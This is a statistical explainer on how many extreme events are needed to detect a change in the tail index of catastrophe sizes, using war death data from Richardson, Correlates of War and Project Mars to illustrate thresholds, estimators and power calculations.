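# How many extreme events it takes to detect a change in catastrophe tails

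## What the tail of a catastrophe distribution is and what would count as a change

Many kinds of catastrophe have heavy-tailed sizes, meaning that small events are common, very large ones are rare, and the rare ones do most of the damage. For example, the two World Wars killed some 36 million people, about 60 per cent of everyone deliberately killed by other people, murders included, between about 1820 and 1950. The figure is based on the work of Lewis Fry Richardson, a British meteorologist who spent his last years listing deadly quarrels of every size. Brian Hayes reviews the list in *Statistics of Deadly Quarrels* (American Scientist, 2002).

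The tail of a distribution is the part that holds the large, rare values. Judging whether the world has become safer requires looking at the tail, because a count of events ignores their severity, meaning their size (for a war, usually the number of battle deaths). Clauset, Walter, Cederman and Gleditsch point out in *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars* (2025) that one war with 500,000 dead is clearly worse than ten wars with 5,000 dead each, though a count of wars would rank the ten as worse. The tail is difficult to study because the events that provide the most information about it are very rare.

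### Richardson's two claims

Richardson claimed that the sizes of wars follow a power law and that their outbreaks follow a Poisson process.

Richardson grouped the quarrels of 1820 to 1945 into powers of ten by death toll. Cederman (2001), in *Modeling the Self-Organized Criticality of War Size*, reports 188 quarrels with around 1,000 dead, 63 with around 10,000, 24 with around 100,000, 5 with around a million, and 2 with around ten million. By Richardson's reckoning, each tenfold increase in severity divided the number of events by a little under three. The ratios between the largest classes are irregular, as one would expect with counts of 5 and 2. A power law is a distribution in which this factor is the same everywhere on the scale, so frequency falls by the same factor from ten thousand dead to a hundred thousand as from one million to ten million.

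In *The Distribution of Wars in Time*, Richardson (1944) counted how many wars began in each year from 1500 to 1931, using a list compiled by the political scientist Quincy Wright. There were 299 outbreaks in 432 years. No war began in 223 of those years, one began in 142, two in 48, three in 15 and four in 4. A Poisson process with the same average predicts 216, 150, 52, 12 and 2. In such a process, events occur independently of each other, with the same small chance at every moment, however long ago the last one occurred. Its only parameter is the arrival rate λ, the average number of events per year, which is 299/432, or about 0.7, for Wright's list. The chance of exactly k events in t years is e^(−λt) × (λt)^k / k!, and the chance of none is e^(−λt).

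A constant λ describes wars across the whole world but not those between any one pair of rivals. *Testing the Power-Law Hypothesis of the Inter-Conflict Interval* (2023) examined the gaps between successive conflicts within the same pair of states and found that they follow a power law, with many short gaps and a few extremely long ones. When the study pooled all the pairs, the gaps fitted the exponential distribution that a Poisson process implies. Both results can hold because many separate streams of clustered events tend to look like a Poisson process when added together.

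Together, the two claims describe a stationary model, one whose rules do not change over time. A stationary process can still produce thirty terrible years and then sixty calm ones, and this variation causes most of the difficulty in detecting a change.

### Threshold, exponent and tail index

Clauset, Shalizi and Newman (2007) explain in *Power-law distributions in empirical data* that when a real quantity follows a power law, it usually does so only above some minimum value. That minimum is the threshold, written u below, and the fit leaves out every smaller event. Above the threshold, the probability density is proportional to x^(−α), where α is the exponent. They also caution that we can say at most that real data are consistent with a power law, because other distributions, such as the log-normal, can closely imitate one over many orders of magnitude.

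The density is awkward to think with. The chance that an event above the threshold reaches at least size x is easier, and summing the density from x upwards takes one off the exponent:

P(size ≥ x) = (x/u)^(−θ), where θ = α − 1

θ is the tail index, and a smaller θ means a heavier tail. If frequency falls threefold for every tenfold rise in size, θ is the base-10 logarithm of 3, or about 0.48. Cederman plotted wars between states from 1820 to 1997, using the Correlates of War data set (the standard academic catalogue), and found a slope that corresponds to θ = 0.41. A later fit by Clauset (2019), in *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars*, puts it at 0.53 for the larger wars. Newman's earlier review, *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law*, has 0.80, but for deaths relative to the combined populations of the countries at war. The estimates differ with the unit and the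 method, though all of them lie below 1.

The table shows what θ does. Sizes are in multiples of the threshold.

| Tail index θ | Median event | Average event | Chance of 10× or more | Chance of 100× or more | Chance of 1,000× or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4.0 | infinite | 1 in 3.2 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 32 |
| 0.75 | 2.5 | infinite | 1 in 5.6 | 1 in 32 | 1 in 178 |
| 1.0 | 2.0 | infinite | 1 in 10 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 |
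| 1.5 | 1.6 | 3.0 | 1 in 32 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 31,600 |

With a threshold of 10,000 deaths, the last column corresponds to a war that kills ten million. Raising θ from 0.5 to 0.75 lowers the median war from 40,000 deaths to 25,000, which few people would notice in a short record of badly counted events. It also cuts the chance that a war kills ten million or more by a factor of nearly six. So a change that matters a great deal for the largest events can be hard to see in the ordinary events that make up most of the record.

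### Why everyone works with logarithms

For each event above the threshold u, y = ln(x/u) is the natural logarithm of its size x divided by the threshold. Then y exceeds a value t when x exceeds u × e^t, and the formula above gives the probability of that as e^(−θt). So y follows an exponential distribution with rate θ. Its mean is 1/θ, which is finite for every positive θ, even when the mean of the sizes themselves is infinite.

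The maximum-likelihood estimate of θ (the value under which the observed data are most probable) is the number of events divided by the sum of the natural logarithms of their sizes, with each size first divided by the threshold. For example, if the threshold is 10,000 deaths and five wars killed 12,000, 20,000, 35,000, 90,000 and 1,000,000 people, the logarithms are 0.18, 0.69, 1.25, 2.20 and 4.61. They sum to 8.93, so the estimate is 5/8.93 ≈ 0.56. If the largest war had killed two million, the total dead would nearly double, but the estimate would fall only to 0.52.

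That tolerance is useful because death tolls are poor data. Richardson estimated that historians could usually determine the number of dead to within a factor of three, and he measured deadly quarrels by the base-10 logarithm of the deaths for much the same reason.

Older work often plotted the data on doubly logarithmic axes and fitted a straight line instead. Clauset and colleagues tested both methods on 10,000 artificial data points generated with α set to 2.5. Maximum likelihood gave 2.50, while a line through a histogram with equal-width bins gave 1.39. A line through the cumulative curve, the method Cederman used, gave 2.48, but the error bars from such a fit are far too narrow.

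### Why the average fails and quiet stretches appear

Richardson's size classes illustrate how an average can be infinite. Multiplying each class's count by its round number of dead gives totals of 188,000, 630,000, 2.4 million, 5 million and 20 million, so each class holds fewer events than the one below it but more deaths. When θ is below 1, frequency falls by less than tenfold for each tenfold increase in size, so each larger class adds more to the sum, which grows without limit. At θ = 1 the classes contribute equally, and the sum still grows without limit. This explains the infinite averages in the table.

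Any finite list of wars has an average, but as Newman's review explains, that figure is no guide to what another sample from the same process would give. The running average drifts down through a series of modest wars, jumps after a very large one, then drifts down again, so someone who looks during a drift sees what looks like progress. No war can kill more people than there are, and strictly speaking this ceiling makes the underlying average finite. But that average depends mostly on where the ceiling sits, and the record contains almost no information about that.

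Clauset illustrates power laws with human height. If the heights of Americans followed a power law with the same average as their real heights, about 1.7 metres, some 180 million people would be 17 centimetres tall and one would be as tall as the Empire State Building. Someone who met these people in random order would see long runs of tiny people, but those runs would not help predict whether the next person was a giant.

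Random timing can also leave long gaps between very large events. Suppose events above the threshold arrive once every four years on average and θ is 0.5. Events at least a hundred times the threshold then occur once every 40 years on average, and the chance of seeing none in a given half-century is e^(−50/40), or 29 per cent. Events at least a thousand times the threshold occur once every 126 years on average, and the chance of seeing none in a given century is 45 per cent.

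The typical largest event in a sample of n events grows roughly as n^(1/θ), or as n² when θ = 0.5. A recent period with a quarter as many events as the earlier one will therefore usually have a worst event about a sixteenth as large, even if the tail has not changed. This makes comparing the worst war of one era with the worst war of a longer one almost useless as a test for change.

### False alarms and missed changes

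Suppose a country has long averaged five severe industrial accidents a decade and then tightens its safety law. An inspector decides to announce an improvement if the next decade has no more than one. Even if the law had no effect, the Poisson formula gives a 4 per cent chance of one or fewer accidents in that decade, and announcing an improvement would then be a false alarm. The significance level is the risk of a false alarm that the tester accepts in advance, usually 5 per cent.

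Suppose the law halved the rate. The chance of seeing one accident or none is only 29 per cent, so the inspector will miss the change 71 times in 100. The 29 per cent is the test's power, the probability that it detects a change of a given size when the change is real. If the inspector relaxes the rule to two accidents, power rises to 54 per cent, but the false-alarm rate also rises, to 12 per cent. With more events, the inspector can improve both. After four decades the inspector would expect 20 accidents without the law and 10 with it, and a rule of "twelve or fewer" has a false-alarm rate of 4 per cent and a power of 79 per cent. Researchers usually aim for a power of 80 per cent, and a record's minimum detectable change is the smallest change that a test on it would detect with that power. The example also makes the inspector's task easier by treating the old rate as exactly known.

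The power to detect a change depends on the test as well as the amount of data. Richardson's counts of war outbreaks fit a Poisson distribution when he grouped them into one-year or three-year periods. He compared the one-year test to mincing meat, after which nobody can see the fat and the lean. When he divided the same 432 years into eight periods of 54 years, the counts ranged from 16 outbreaks (1716 to 1769) to 54 (1824 to 1877). In a Poisson process the variance of such counts equals their mean, but here it was 3.6 times the mean, which would happen by chance less than once in a thousand trials. There was no overall drift between the two halves of the 432 years, which had 143 and 156 outbreaks.

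So the arrival rate on Wright's list varied from one generation to the next, but the year-by-year test had too little power to show it. It is less clear how much weight this deserves, because Wright admitted wars partly for their legal or political importance, and Richardson counted the First World War as five wars to make the entries less unequal. Richardson preferred his own list, which he had defined by deaths alone. The 63 smaller quarrels on that list between 1820 and 1929 also fitted the Poisson law, but he tested them in one-year cells, where a slow change would be hardest to see. He wrote of passing this kind of test that "all that we can say is that so far there is no objection."

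### What could change

Under this model, the yearly rate of events of size x or more is λ × (x/u)^(−θ), so it can change in only a few ways.

The arrival rate λ can change. Suppose wars that kill more than 10,000 people occur once every four years on average, and θ = 0.5. A war that kills more than ten million then occurs once every 126 years on average. If λ halves, the average wait doubles to 253 years. Wars of every size become rarer in the same proportion, so the smaller, more common wars provide evidence of the change.

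The tail index θ can change while λ, the rate at which wars cross the threshold, stays the same. If θ rises from 0.5 to 0.75, the expected wait for a war that kills at least ten million people grows to about 711 years. Counting the wars that cross the threshold cannot detect this change, because it affects only their sizes.

The ends of the power law's range can also move. If every war became twice as deadly, the point where the power law begins would double and θ would stay the same, but the arrival rate above a fixed threshold would appear to rise by a factor of 2^θ. A change in the upper limit is harder to detect. At θ = 0.5, a new cap at a hundred times the threshold would remove one event in ten, and it might take decades to notice that they were missing. A rise in the limit would be undetectable until an event exceeded the old one. Hayes observes that humanity now has the means to fight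 a war that kills a hundred million or a billion people, and no list of past wars contains an event of that size.

A record of catastrophes contains a few dozen sizes and dates. The process that produces them generates long calms and sudden, very large events even when the process itself doesn't change. How many events does it take to distinguish a change in the tail from this noise?

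## Choosing the events, the unit and the threshold

The number of events available for a test depends on what counts as an event. Lists of wars differ on who can fight one, how many people must die, and where one war stops and the next begins. Any of these rules can make two periods look different even when war itself has not changed.

### Two lists of wars

Most statistical work on war uses data from the Correlates of War project, founded by David Singer and Melvin Small, particularly its list of wars between states. The political scientist Jason Lyall published a newer data set, Project Mars, in 2020.

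| | Correlates of War, wars between states | Project Mars |
|---|---|---|
| Wars | 95 (1823 to 2003) | 252 (1800 to 2011) |
| Who can fight one | Recognised states | Any group whose armed forces fight conventional battles |
| Smallest war admitted | 1,000 battle deaths within twelve months | 500 battlefield deaths in the whole war |
| Deaths counted | Soldiers who died in combat, or of wounds or disease in the war theatre | Soldiers who died in combat |
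| Rate of new wars in the 19th century, compared with after 1950 | About half | Nearly double |

The two lists disagree about the 19th century mainly because of the rule on recognised states. Correlates of War's *State System Membership (v2024)* counts a territory as a state before 1920 only if it had more than 500,000 people and diplomatic missions with both Britain and France. According to *After the Hemoclysm*, by Spagat, Fagan and Van Weezel, the Correlates of War list for 1816 to 1913 has 16 wars among Europeans, 12 between a European and a non-European country, and 10 without any Europeans. It has no wars in South Asia or sub-Saharan Africa in those years, and none involving China until 1884, so it omits the Opium Wars. The American, Russian, Spanish and Chinese civil wars are missing too. Of the 20 deadliest wars that are on the Mars list but not on the Correlates of War list, ten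 are from the 19th century and three began after 1950.

The baseline for a before-and-after comparison depends on the list. On the Mars list, new wars fell from 1.34 a year between 1800 and 1950 to 0.80 a year between 1951 and 2011. On the older list, the 19th century was the quieter period. Spagat and colleagues find a decline after 1950 and argue that the older list obscures it. The start date also matters. Correlates of War begins in 1816, just after the Napoleonic Wars, which makes the early period look calmer. Mars includes those wars but omits the French Revolutionary Wars before them.

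Correlates of War keeps separate lists for colonial wars, civil wars and wars without any state, and a researcher can pool them. But Spagat and colleagues warn that the death counts on the colonial and civil lists often look more like excess deaths (everyone who died because of the war, including from hunger and disease) than battle deaths. Pooling can also create a false change. Since 1946 there have been 191 civil wars and 38 wars between states, according to *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars*. The median civil war in that period killed 684 people in battle, while the median war between states since 1823 killed 7,900. If civil wars make up a growing share of a pooled list, the typical war on the list gets smaller, even if neither kind of war has changed.

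Mars covers only conventional wars, so a shift from pitched battles to guerrilla fighting would look like a decline in war. This is less of a problem for the far tail than for the total count, because Spagat and colleagues say they know of no purely unconventional war large enough to rank among the ten deadliest.

### Splitting and merging wars

Sarkees's *The COW Typology of War* describes how the Correlates of War project separates one war from the next. The project codes a new war when fighting resumes after a lapse of more than a year or when the main combatants change. It codes Vietnam as a civil war from 1960 and as a war between states from 1965, when the United States began bombing the North, so it lists the earlier deaths under the civil war.

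Other cases have no obvious answer. In *Changepoint analysis of historical battle deaths*, Fagan, Knight and colleagues (2019) ask whether the fronts of the Second World War were separate wars, and whether the two World Wars were active periods of a single war. They date each merged war by its start, but point out that a single date is awkward for cases such as the Sino-Japanese fighting of 1931 to 1945.

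The choice of events, unit and threshold can move the estimated tail index by as much as sampling error does. Clauset's fit to the Correlates of War list has 51 wars above a threshold of 7,061 deaths and a tail index θ of 0.53, with a standard error of 0.07. The largest is the Second World War, with 16.6 million battle deaths. Splitting it into five equal wars of 3.3 million lowers θ to 0.46. The tail looks heavier because one enormous war has become five that are still extremely large. Splitting a war near the threshold can instead remove it from the sample. A war with 12,000 dead and a two-year lull in the middle becomes two wars of 6,000, both below the threshold.

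The unit can also be much smaller than a war. The exponent α is about 1.5 to 1.7 for whole wars, but *Toward a Unified Understanding of Casualty Distributions in Human Conflict* (2019) reports generally higher exponents for individual events within a war. Its simulations show that adding these events up into wars accounts for the difference. In *Patterns in conflict dynamics in Yemen and Syria*, most fitted exponents lie between 2.5 and 3.5. A record that used whole wars for the 19th century and single attacks for the 21st would therefore show a large rise in α, which someone could easily mistake for evidence that the world had become safer.

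### How uncertain the death counts are

The Taiping Rebellion, a civil war in 19th-century China, is an extreme case of how much death counts can differ. Fagan and colleagues found that Correlates of War lists about 111,000 battle deaths for the war's second phase and gives the first phase as unknown. Mars lists roughly 100,000 soldiers killed in action. The usual figure for all deaths is 20 million, and some estimates reach 70 million. Civilian deaths, famine and disease account for much of the gap, but one source puts military deaths alone at 5 million.

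Even so, the effect on θ is small because the estimate uses the logarithms of death tolls. Adding the Taiping Rebellion to Clauset's 51 wars would leave θ at 0.53 if we counted it as 100,000 deaths. Counting it as 20 million would lower θ to 0.50, a change of less than half the standard error.

The Iran-Iraq war of 1980 to 1988 is similar. Spagat and colleagues, citing the political scientist Bethany Lacina, say that Correlates of War overstates its battle deaths by a factor of at least two. That count makes it the third-largest war on the list. In a sample of 20 recent wars with θ at 0.53, halving the largest one would raise θ only to 0.54.

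Errors in the same direction throughout a period are worse because they don't average out. Sarkees reports that one source can give two or three times as many deaths as another, and that governments often understate their own losses. When sources give only total casualties, the project assumes three wounded for every soldier killed, based on a study of 19th-century wars. Modern medicine saves more of the wounded, so applying that ratio to a recent war would overstate deaths.

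Medicine also affects which wars get onto a list. The political scientist Tanisha Fazal has argued that some of the apparent decline in war comes from wounds becoming less deadly. If better medicine halved the deaths from the same amount of fighting, the number of wars above a fixed threshold would drop by 31 per cent, but θ would stay at 0.53. Spagat and colleagues accept that the effect is real, but they see the saved lives as part of the decline of war. Which view is right depends on whether the question is about deaths or fighting.

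Datasets also differ in whether they count deaths from disease. Spagat and colleagues seem to equate battle deaths in Correlates of War with soldiers killed in action in Mars, but Sarkees's definition of the former includes deaths from disease in the war theatre. According to work that Spagat and colleagues cite, in every American war before the Second World War, infectious disease killed more American soldiers than the enemy did. Older wars should therefore look larger under the Correlates of War rule, at least where the sources recorded disease. Some researchers also divide deaths by world population, but Clauset warns that population has grown so much in 200 years that this would make even an unchanging process seem to decline.

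### Choosing the threshold

After settling the list, a researcher has to decide where the heavy tail starts. Some plot the data and judge by eye where the curve becomes straight. Others keep a fixed share of the data, such as the largest tenth, which would leave about ten of the 95 wars.

Clauset and colleagues recommend a more objective method. They try each observed size as the threshold, discard the smaller events, and estimate α from the rest by maximum likelihood. They then keep the threshold that gives the smallest Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, which measures the distance between the data and the fitted curve. At every size, they compare the share of the remaining events that are at least that large with the share the fitted curve predicts, and the statistic is the largest gap between the two.

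In the earlier example of five wars above a threshold of 10,000 deaths, where θ was 0.56, the largest gap between the data and the curve is at the war that killed a million people. One of the five wars, or 20 per cent, was that large, while the curve predicts 8 per cent, so the distance is 0.12.

The distance between the data and the fitted power law is large when the threshold is too low, because the smaller events don't follow a power law, and when it is too high, because a handful of events scatters widely around any curve. For the 95 wars between states, the distance is smallest at a threshold of 7,061 deaths, which leaves 51 wars and gives α = 1.53 ± 0.07.

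Lowering the threshold makes the estimate of θ more precise but can bias it. The standard error is roughly θ/√n, where n is the number of events above the threshold. If the power law held all the way down to 1,000 deaths with θ at 0.53, the median war would have killed about 3,700 people. The actual median is 7,900, so there are fewer small wars than the power law predicts. If we fitted all 95 wars, θ would come out between 0.34 and 0.49, depending on where the 44 smaller wars fall between 1,000 and 7,061 deaths. The standard error would shrink to about 0.04 or 0.05, but the estimate would be biased.

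Setting the threshold too high does less harm than setting it too low, but it still makes the estimate less precise. At 26,625 deaths, above which Clauset calls a war "large", only 24 wars remain and the standard error grows to 0.11. In simulations where they knew the true threshold, Clauset and colleagues found that the estimate's error grew much faster below that threshold than above it, so they advise erring slightly high.

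Clauset also tested whether a power law could plausibly have produced the 51 war sizes at or above the threshold of 7,061. He simulated samples from the fitted model, and 78 per cent of them were at least as far from a power law as the real wars were. The model therefore passed comfortably, but small samples pass this test easily. Clauset and colleagues suggest at least 50 events for a reliable α. In a deliberately hard test, they needed about 1,000 events above the threshold to locate it well. That is not a universal minimum, but 51 is far below it. The θ/√n formula also treats the threshold as known. To include the uncertainty about it, they recommend resampling the data many times and choosing the threshold again each time.

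A comparison of two periods should use the same threshold for both. If each period has its own threshold, the two exponents describe different ranges of war size, and a difference between them may only reflect the bend in the curve at small sizes.

### The generalized Pareto alternative

A pure power law starts abruptly at the threshold u. The generalized Pareto distribution, which is standard in extreme value theory (the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values), allows the curve to bend first:

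P(size ≥ x) = (1 + ξ(x − u)/σ)^(−1/ξ)

Here ξ is the shape, which equals 1/θ for a heavy tail, and σ is a scale that controls how quickly the curve falls just above the threshold. If σ = ξu, the formula reduces to the pure power law. Otherwise the curve approaches a power law only at large sizes, with no exact point where the power law begins.

The generalized Pareto curve's extra parameter makes a lower threshold safer, but it also makes the estimate of θ less precise. In large samples, the standard error of θ is 1 + θ times as large as under a pure power law. For wars that is 1.53 times as large, and offsetting it would take 2.3 times as many events. Even if a generalized Pareto curve fitted all 95 wars well, the standard error would be about 0.08, slightly larger than the 0.07 from a power law fitted to 51 wars. With a record this short, the generalized Pareto curve is probably better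 as a check on the power law than as a replacement for it.

### When better records look like a change

Small events are the easiest to miss, and record-keeping improves over time. Singer and Small originally left the deaths of non-state fighters out of their colonial war counts, because these deaths often "went uncounted or unrecorded". Sarkees reports that when the project later included them, significantly more colonial wars qualified.

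Suppose θ is 0.5 throughout, but the early records miss half of the events smaller than ten times the threshold, while the later records are complete. The estimate of θ will be about 0.39 for the early period and 0.50 for the later one. The arrival rate will appear to rise by half, and the predicted chance that an event reaches a thousand times the threshold will appear to fall from 1 in 15 to 1 in 32. Better record-keeping alone would therefore make wars appear more frequent and less severe.

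One check is to count only the events above ten times the threshold, which both sets of records cover fully. Their yearly rate would be the same in both periods. The safest fix is to raise the threshold to that level for the whole analysis. This discards 68 per cent of the events in the complete record, which makes the standard error of θ 1.8 times as large. It also can't restore a war that a list excludes for other reasons, as the Correlates of War list of wars between states excludes the Taiping Rebellion.

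## How many events it takes to detect a changed exponent

Suppose the list, the unit and the threshold are all settled, and someone proposes that an event in a known year, such as the founding of an international court, made large wars less severe. The simplest check is to compare the tail index θ estimated from the wars before that year with the one estimated from the wars after it. The estimates will differ even if nothing changed, because each comes from a limited number of wars. The number of wars needed to tell a real change from this scatter depends mostly on the size of the change.

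### The sample size when the date is known

The standard error of θ is about θ/√n for n events above the threshold, so the relative error is about 1/√n. For small errors, the relative error in θ is about the same as the absolute error in ln θ, so the estimate of ln θ has a variance of about 1/n, whatever the value of θ. With fifty events, the standard error is about 14 per cent of the tail index, whether the events are wars, epidemics or stock-market crashes.

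Let r be the ratio of the later tail index to the earlier one. With n events on each side of the date, each estimate of ln θ has variance 1/n, so the difference between the two, which estimates ln r, has variance 2/n.

A test at the 5 per cent level announces a change if this difference is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. If the true difference were exactly 1.96 standard errors, the estimate would fall short half the time, so the power would be only 50 per cent. For 80 per cent power, the true difference has to be another 0.84 standard errors larger, or 2.80 in all. Setting ln r equal to 2.80 × √(2/n) and solving for n gives:

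n = 2 × 2.80² / (ln r)² ≈ 15.7 / (ln r)²

The table applies this to wars. The 51 wars in Clauset's fit began from 1823 to 2003, about one every three and a half years. The last column shows how each change would affect the largest wars. At θ = 0.53, about one in 61 wars above the threshold reaches the size of the Second World War.

| Ratio r | θ after the change, starting from 0.53 | Events needed on each side | Years needed on each side | Factor by which a war of Second World War size becomes less likely |
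|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 0.58 | 1,730 | 6,140 | 1.5 |
| 1.25 | 0.66 | 315 | 1,120 | 2.8 |
| 1.5 | 0.80 | 96 | 340 | 7.8 |
| 2 | 1.06 | 33 | 117 | 61 |
| 3 | 1.59 | 13 | 46 | 3,750 |

If a change made a randomly chosen large war eight times less likely to become another Second World War, detecting it from the sizes of wars would take about 340 years of data before the change and about 340 years after it.

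The years in the table assume that wars keep occurring at the old rate. If wars also became half as frequent, the later period would have to last twice as long. The formula also assumes one test at the end, rather than a test after every new war.

The number of events needed grows quickly as r approaches 1 because n is inversely proportional to the square of ln r, so halving ln r quadruples n. A rise and a fall by the same factor take the same number of events to detect. For example, ln 2 and ln ½ have the same size, so detecting a doubling takes as many events as detecting a halving. The ratio r compares tail indices (θ), not exponents (α). Doubling θ from 0.53 to 1.06 raises α from 1.53 to 2.06, an increase of only about a third.

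Someone who cares only about improvement can use a one-sided test, which puts the whole 5 per cent risk of a false alarm in that direction. The constant then drops from 15.7 to 12.4, so a ratio of 1.5 needs 75 events on each side of the change instead of 96. However, this test cannot detect that wars have become more severe.

### Why the short past is the bottleneck

The table assumes that both periods can grow as long as necessary. The later one can, if we wait, but the earlier one has 51 wars and will always have 51 wars. With m later wars, the variance of the estimated ln r is 1/51 + 1/m, and 80 per cent power requires:

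1/m = (ln r)² / 7.85 − 1/51

If θ triples, the test needs about 8 later wars, or 28 years, to reach 80 per cent power. If θ doubles, it needs about 24 wars, or 85 years. A ratio of 1.75 requires 49 wars, or 175 years, and a ratio of 1.5 requires about 750 wars, or more than 2,600 years. Below a ratio of about 1.48 the right-hand side is negative, so no number of later wars gives the test 80 per cent power.

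Waiting for more events shrinks 1/m but leaves 1/51 unchanged. The historical estimate of θ is 0.53, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 0.39 to 0.67. Even if people kept careful records for the next ten thousand years and established that θ is exactly 0.65, they could not say that it had changed, because it might have been 0.65 in the 19th century as well.

For wars, then, no future record could reliably show a change in θ from 0.53 unless it rose to at least 0.78 or fell to 0.36 or below. A rise to 0.78 would make a war of Second World War size about seven times less likely. The test could still detect a smaller change, with a power of about 36 per cent if θ rose by a quarter and the later value were known perfectly. But failing to detect a change would not show that θ had stayed the same.

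Treating 0.53 as the true historical value, and testing only whether later wars depart from it, leaves out the error in that estimate. The test then seems to need just 48 later wars to detect a ratio of 1.5, but with 48 later wars and no real change, it would falsely detect a change 16 per cent of the time instead of 5 per cent.

A longer baseline would help. With n past events, the smallest ratio detectable with 80 per cent power, even with unlimited later data, is e^(2.80/√n). Reducing this to 1.25 takes 158 past events, and reducing it to 1.1 takes about 860. For wars, it's hard to see where the extra events would come from. The 44 smaller wars on the list don't follow the same power law, and going back before 1816 means relying on worse records.

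Having few events since a recent development also limits how small a change in the tail can be detected. With ten events, the minimum detectable ratio of the exponents is 2.4 even if the earlier exponent is known exactly. With five, it is 3.5.

### The exact test for a handful of events

The formula relies on a normal approximation, which gets worse as the number of events falls. An exact alternative is not much harder to use. The logarithms of the sizes relative to the threshold follow an exponential distribution. So if θ is the same in two periods with n₁ and n₂ events, the ratio of the first period's average logarithm to the second's follows an F distribution with 2n₁ and 2n₂ degrees of freedom. This holds for any θ and any number of events, as long as the power law holds above a known threshold and the events are independent.

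For example, the five wars used earlier each killed between 12,000 and 1,000,000 people. With a threshold of 10,000, their logarithms sum to 8.93 and the estimate of θ is 0.56. Suppose five later wars kill 11,000, 15,000, 18,000, 30,000 and 60,000. Their logarithms sum to 3.98, so the new estimate of θ is 1.26. The difference is not significant at the 5 per cent level, even though the estimate has more than doubled and the worst war killed 60,000 people instead of a million. The ratio of the average logarithms is 2.24, and with five wars on each side it would have to exceed 3.72. If θ had not changed, a gap at least this wide in either direction would appear 22 per cent of the time.

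The exact test barely changes the table. It needs 34 events on each side instead of 33 for a ratio of 2, and 14 instead of 13 for a ratio of 3.

It matters more when one group has very few events. Of Clauset's 24 large wars, 19 began between 1823 and 1939 and 5 between 1940 and 2003. The exact test would have 80 per cent power to detect a change between these two groups only if θ had risen by a factor of about 4.7 or fallen by a factor of about 4.

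Small samples also bias the estimate of θ upwards. On average, an estimate from n events is n/(n − 1) times the true value, so it is 25 per cent too high with five events and 2 per cent too high with 51. A short recent period will therefore tend to look slightly safer than a long earlier one, even if the tail is the same. The F-test allows for this, but a direct comparison of the two published estimates doesn't.

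### The Hill estimator and the unknown threshold

Statisticians and economists usually call the maximum-likelihood estimate of θ the Hill estimator, after a 1975 paper by Hill. It uses the k largest observations and takes the next largest as the threshold, rather than fixing a threshold in advance. Clauset and colleagues note that the formula is otherwise the same.

The difficulty is choosing k. Fan, Glynn and Pelger (2018), in *Change-Point Testing and Estimation for Risk Measures in Time Series*, found that published recommendations for change tests range from the top 5 per cent of observations to the top 20 per cent, and they see no generally best choice. Choosing k involves the same trade-off between noise and bias as choosing a threshold. Quintos, Fan and Phillips (2001) point out in *Structural Change Tests in Tail Behaviour and the Asian Crisis* that the choice is also circular, because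 the best k depends on the tail index that k is used to estimate.

The bias can be severe even in a very large sample. *Monte Carlo-based tail exponent estimator* (2012) tested the Hill estimator on simulated series of between 1,000 and 1,000,000 observations. It found that the estimator tends to overestimate the tail index, and judged it unsuitable for some tasks even with 100,000 observations. This is probably because the simulated data approach a power law only far out in the tail, whereas the estimator assumes one from the threshold upwards. A shortage of events can't be the cause, since the largest 1 per cent of 100,000 observations is 1,000 tail events, which would give a random error of only about 3 per cent.

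For a test of change, this means that the table gives the lowest possible numbers, which apply when we know where the power law starts. If we don't trust the threshold, we can fit the generalized Pareto curve instead, but its extra flexibility means the test needs more events. If θ rises from 0.53 by a factor of 1.5, the test needs about 265 events on each side instead of 96. If θ doubles, it needs 108 instead of 33. Even with the curve fitted to all 95 wars on the list as the baseline, the smallest ratio that later data could ever detect is 1.55, compared with 1.48 for the power law fitted to 51 wars.

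Records with small death tolls have another problem, because deaths come in whole numbers and the standard formula assumes a continuous scale. Clauset and colleagues applied the continuous formula to whole-number data with a threshold of 1 and a true α of 2.5, and got an estimate of 4.46. With a threshold of 100 or more the error is usually about 1 per cent or less, so the problem doesn't affect war data, but it could affect a list of industrial accidents that starts at three deaths. Subtracting one half from the threshold in the formula removes most of the error once the threshold is about six or higher.

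Doubling every loss leaves the tail index θ unchanged, so a test on θ can't detect it, however much data there is. For this reason, Fan and colleagues prefer to test for changes in the expected shortfall, which is the average loss among the worst few per cent of days. This works well for stock returns but not for wars, because their method requires a tail index above 2, and at θ = 0.53 the power law has no finite average to compare.

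### Dependence between events

The calculations so far assume that war sizes are independent. Suppose instead that wars came in pairs, and that the log sizes within a pair had a correlation of 0.5, perhaps because the same alliances fought in both. Fifty wars would then carry about as much information as 33 independent ones. Every event count in the table would rise by half, and the smallest detectable ratio for the 51-war baseline would rise from 1.48 to 1.62. The ordinary test, which ignores this dependence, would give false alarms 11 per cent of the time instead of 5.

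Dependence between the sizes of wars affects the estimate of θ, but clustering in time does not make it worse if the sizes are unrelated. *Testing the Power-Law Hypothesis of the Inter-Conflict Interval* found clustering in the dates of conflicts between the same two states. Its model assumes that each pair of states is independent of all the others, which implies that the two World Wars, when many pairs fought at once, were historically unique. These two wars also have the most influence on the tail.

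How a list defines an event can also create dependence. Counting the Second World War as five wars instead of one adds four events to the list, but the five wars' sizes share a cause, so the extra events add less information than four independent events would.

Clauset's test did not reject the power-law model for the 51 wars. The model assumes that war sizes are independent, but a moderate correlation between the sizes of neighbouring wars would be hard to detect with so few events.

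### Testing without a date

Often nobody can name the year of the change in advance. Kim and Lee (2009), in *Test for tail index change in stationary time series*, use a cumulative-sum test, or cusum test, which checks every possible date. It works as follows:

1. Mark the k largest of the n observations as tail events.
2. Go through the record in date order. At each date, compare the number of tail events so far with the number there would be if they were spread evenly. A quarter of the way through, for example, about a quarter of the tail events should have appeared.
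3. Find the date with the largest gap and divide that gap by √k.
4. Announce a change if the result is above 1.35, which gives a 5 per cent false-alarm rate. For a 1 per cent rate, the cut-off is 1.60.

When neighbouring observations depend on each other, Kim and Lee first shrink the result by a factor that reflects how often one tail event directly follows another. They also tried a version that adds up the logarithms of the event sizes instead of counting events. This is closer to a comparison of exponents, but the counting version had more power and a false-alarm rate closer to the intended 5 per cent.

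They simulated series of 1,000 observations, with some dependence between neighbouring observations, in which the tail index fell from 3 to 1, making the tail much heavier. The table shows the share of simulations in which the counting test found the change.

| Position of the break | k = 10 | k = 20 | k = 50 | k = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A quarter of the way through | 6% | 15% | 71% | 84% |
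| Halfway through | 44% | 99% | 99% | 99% |
| Three quarters of the way through | 93% | 97% | 95% | 82% |

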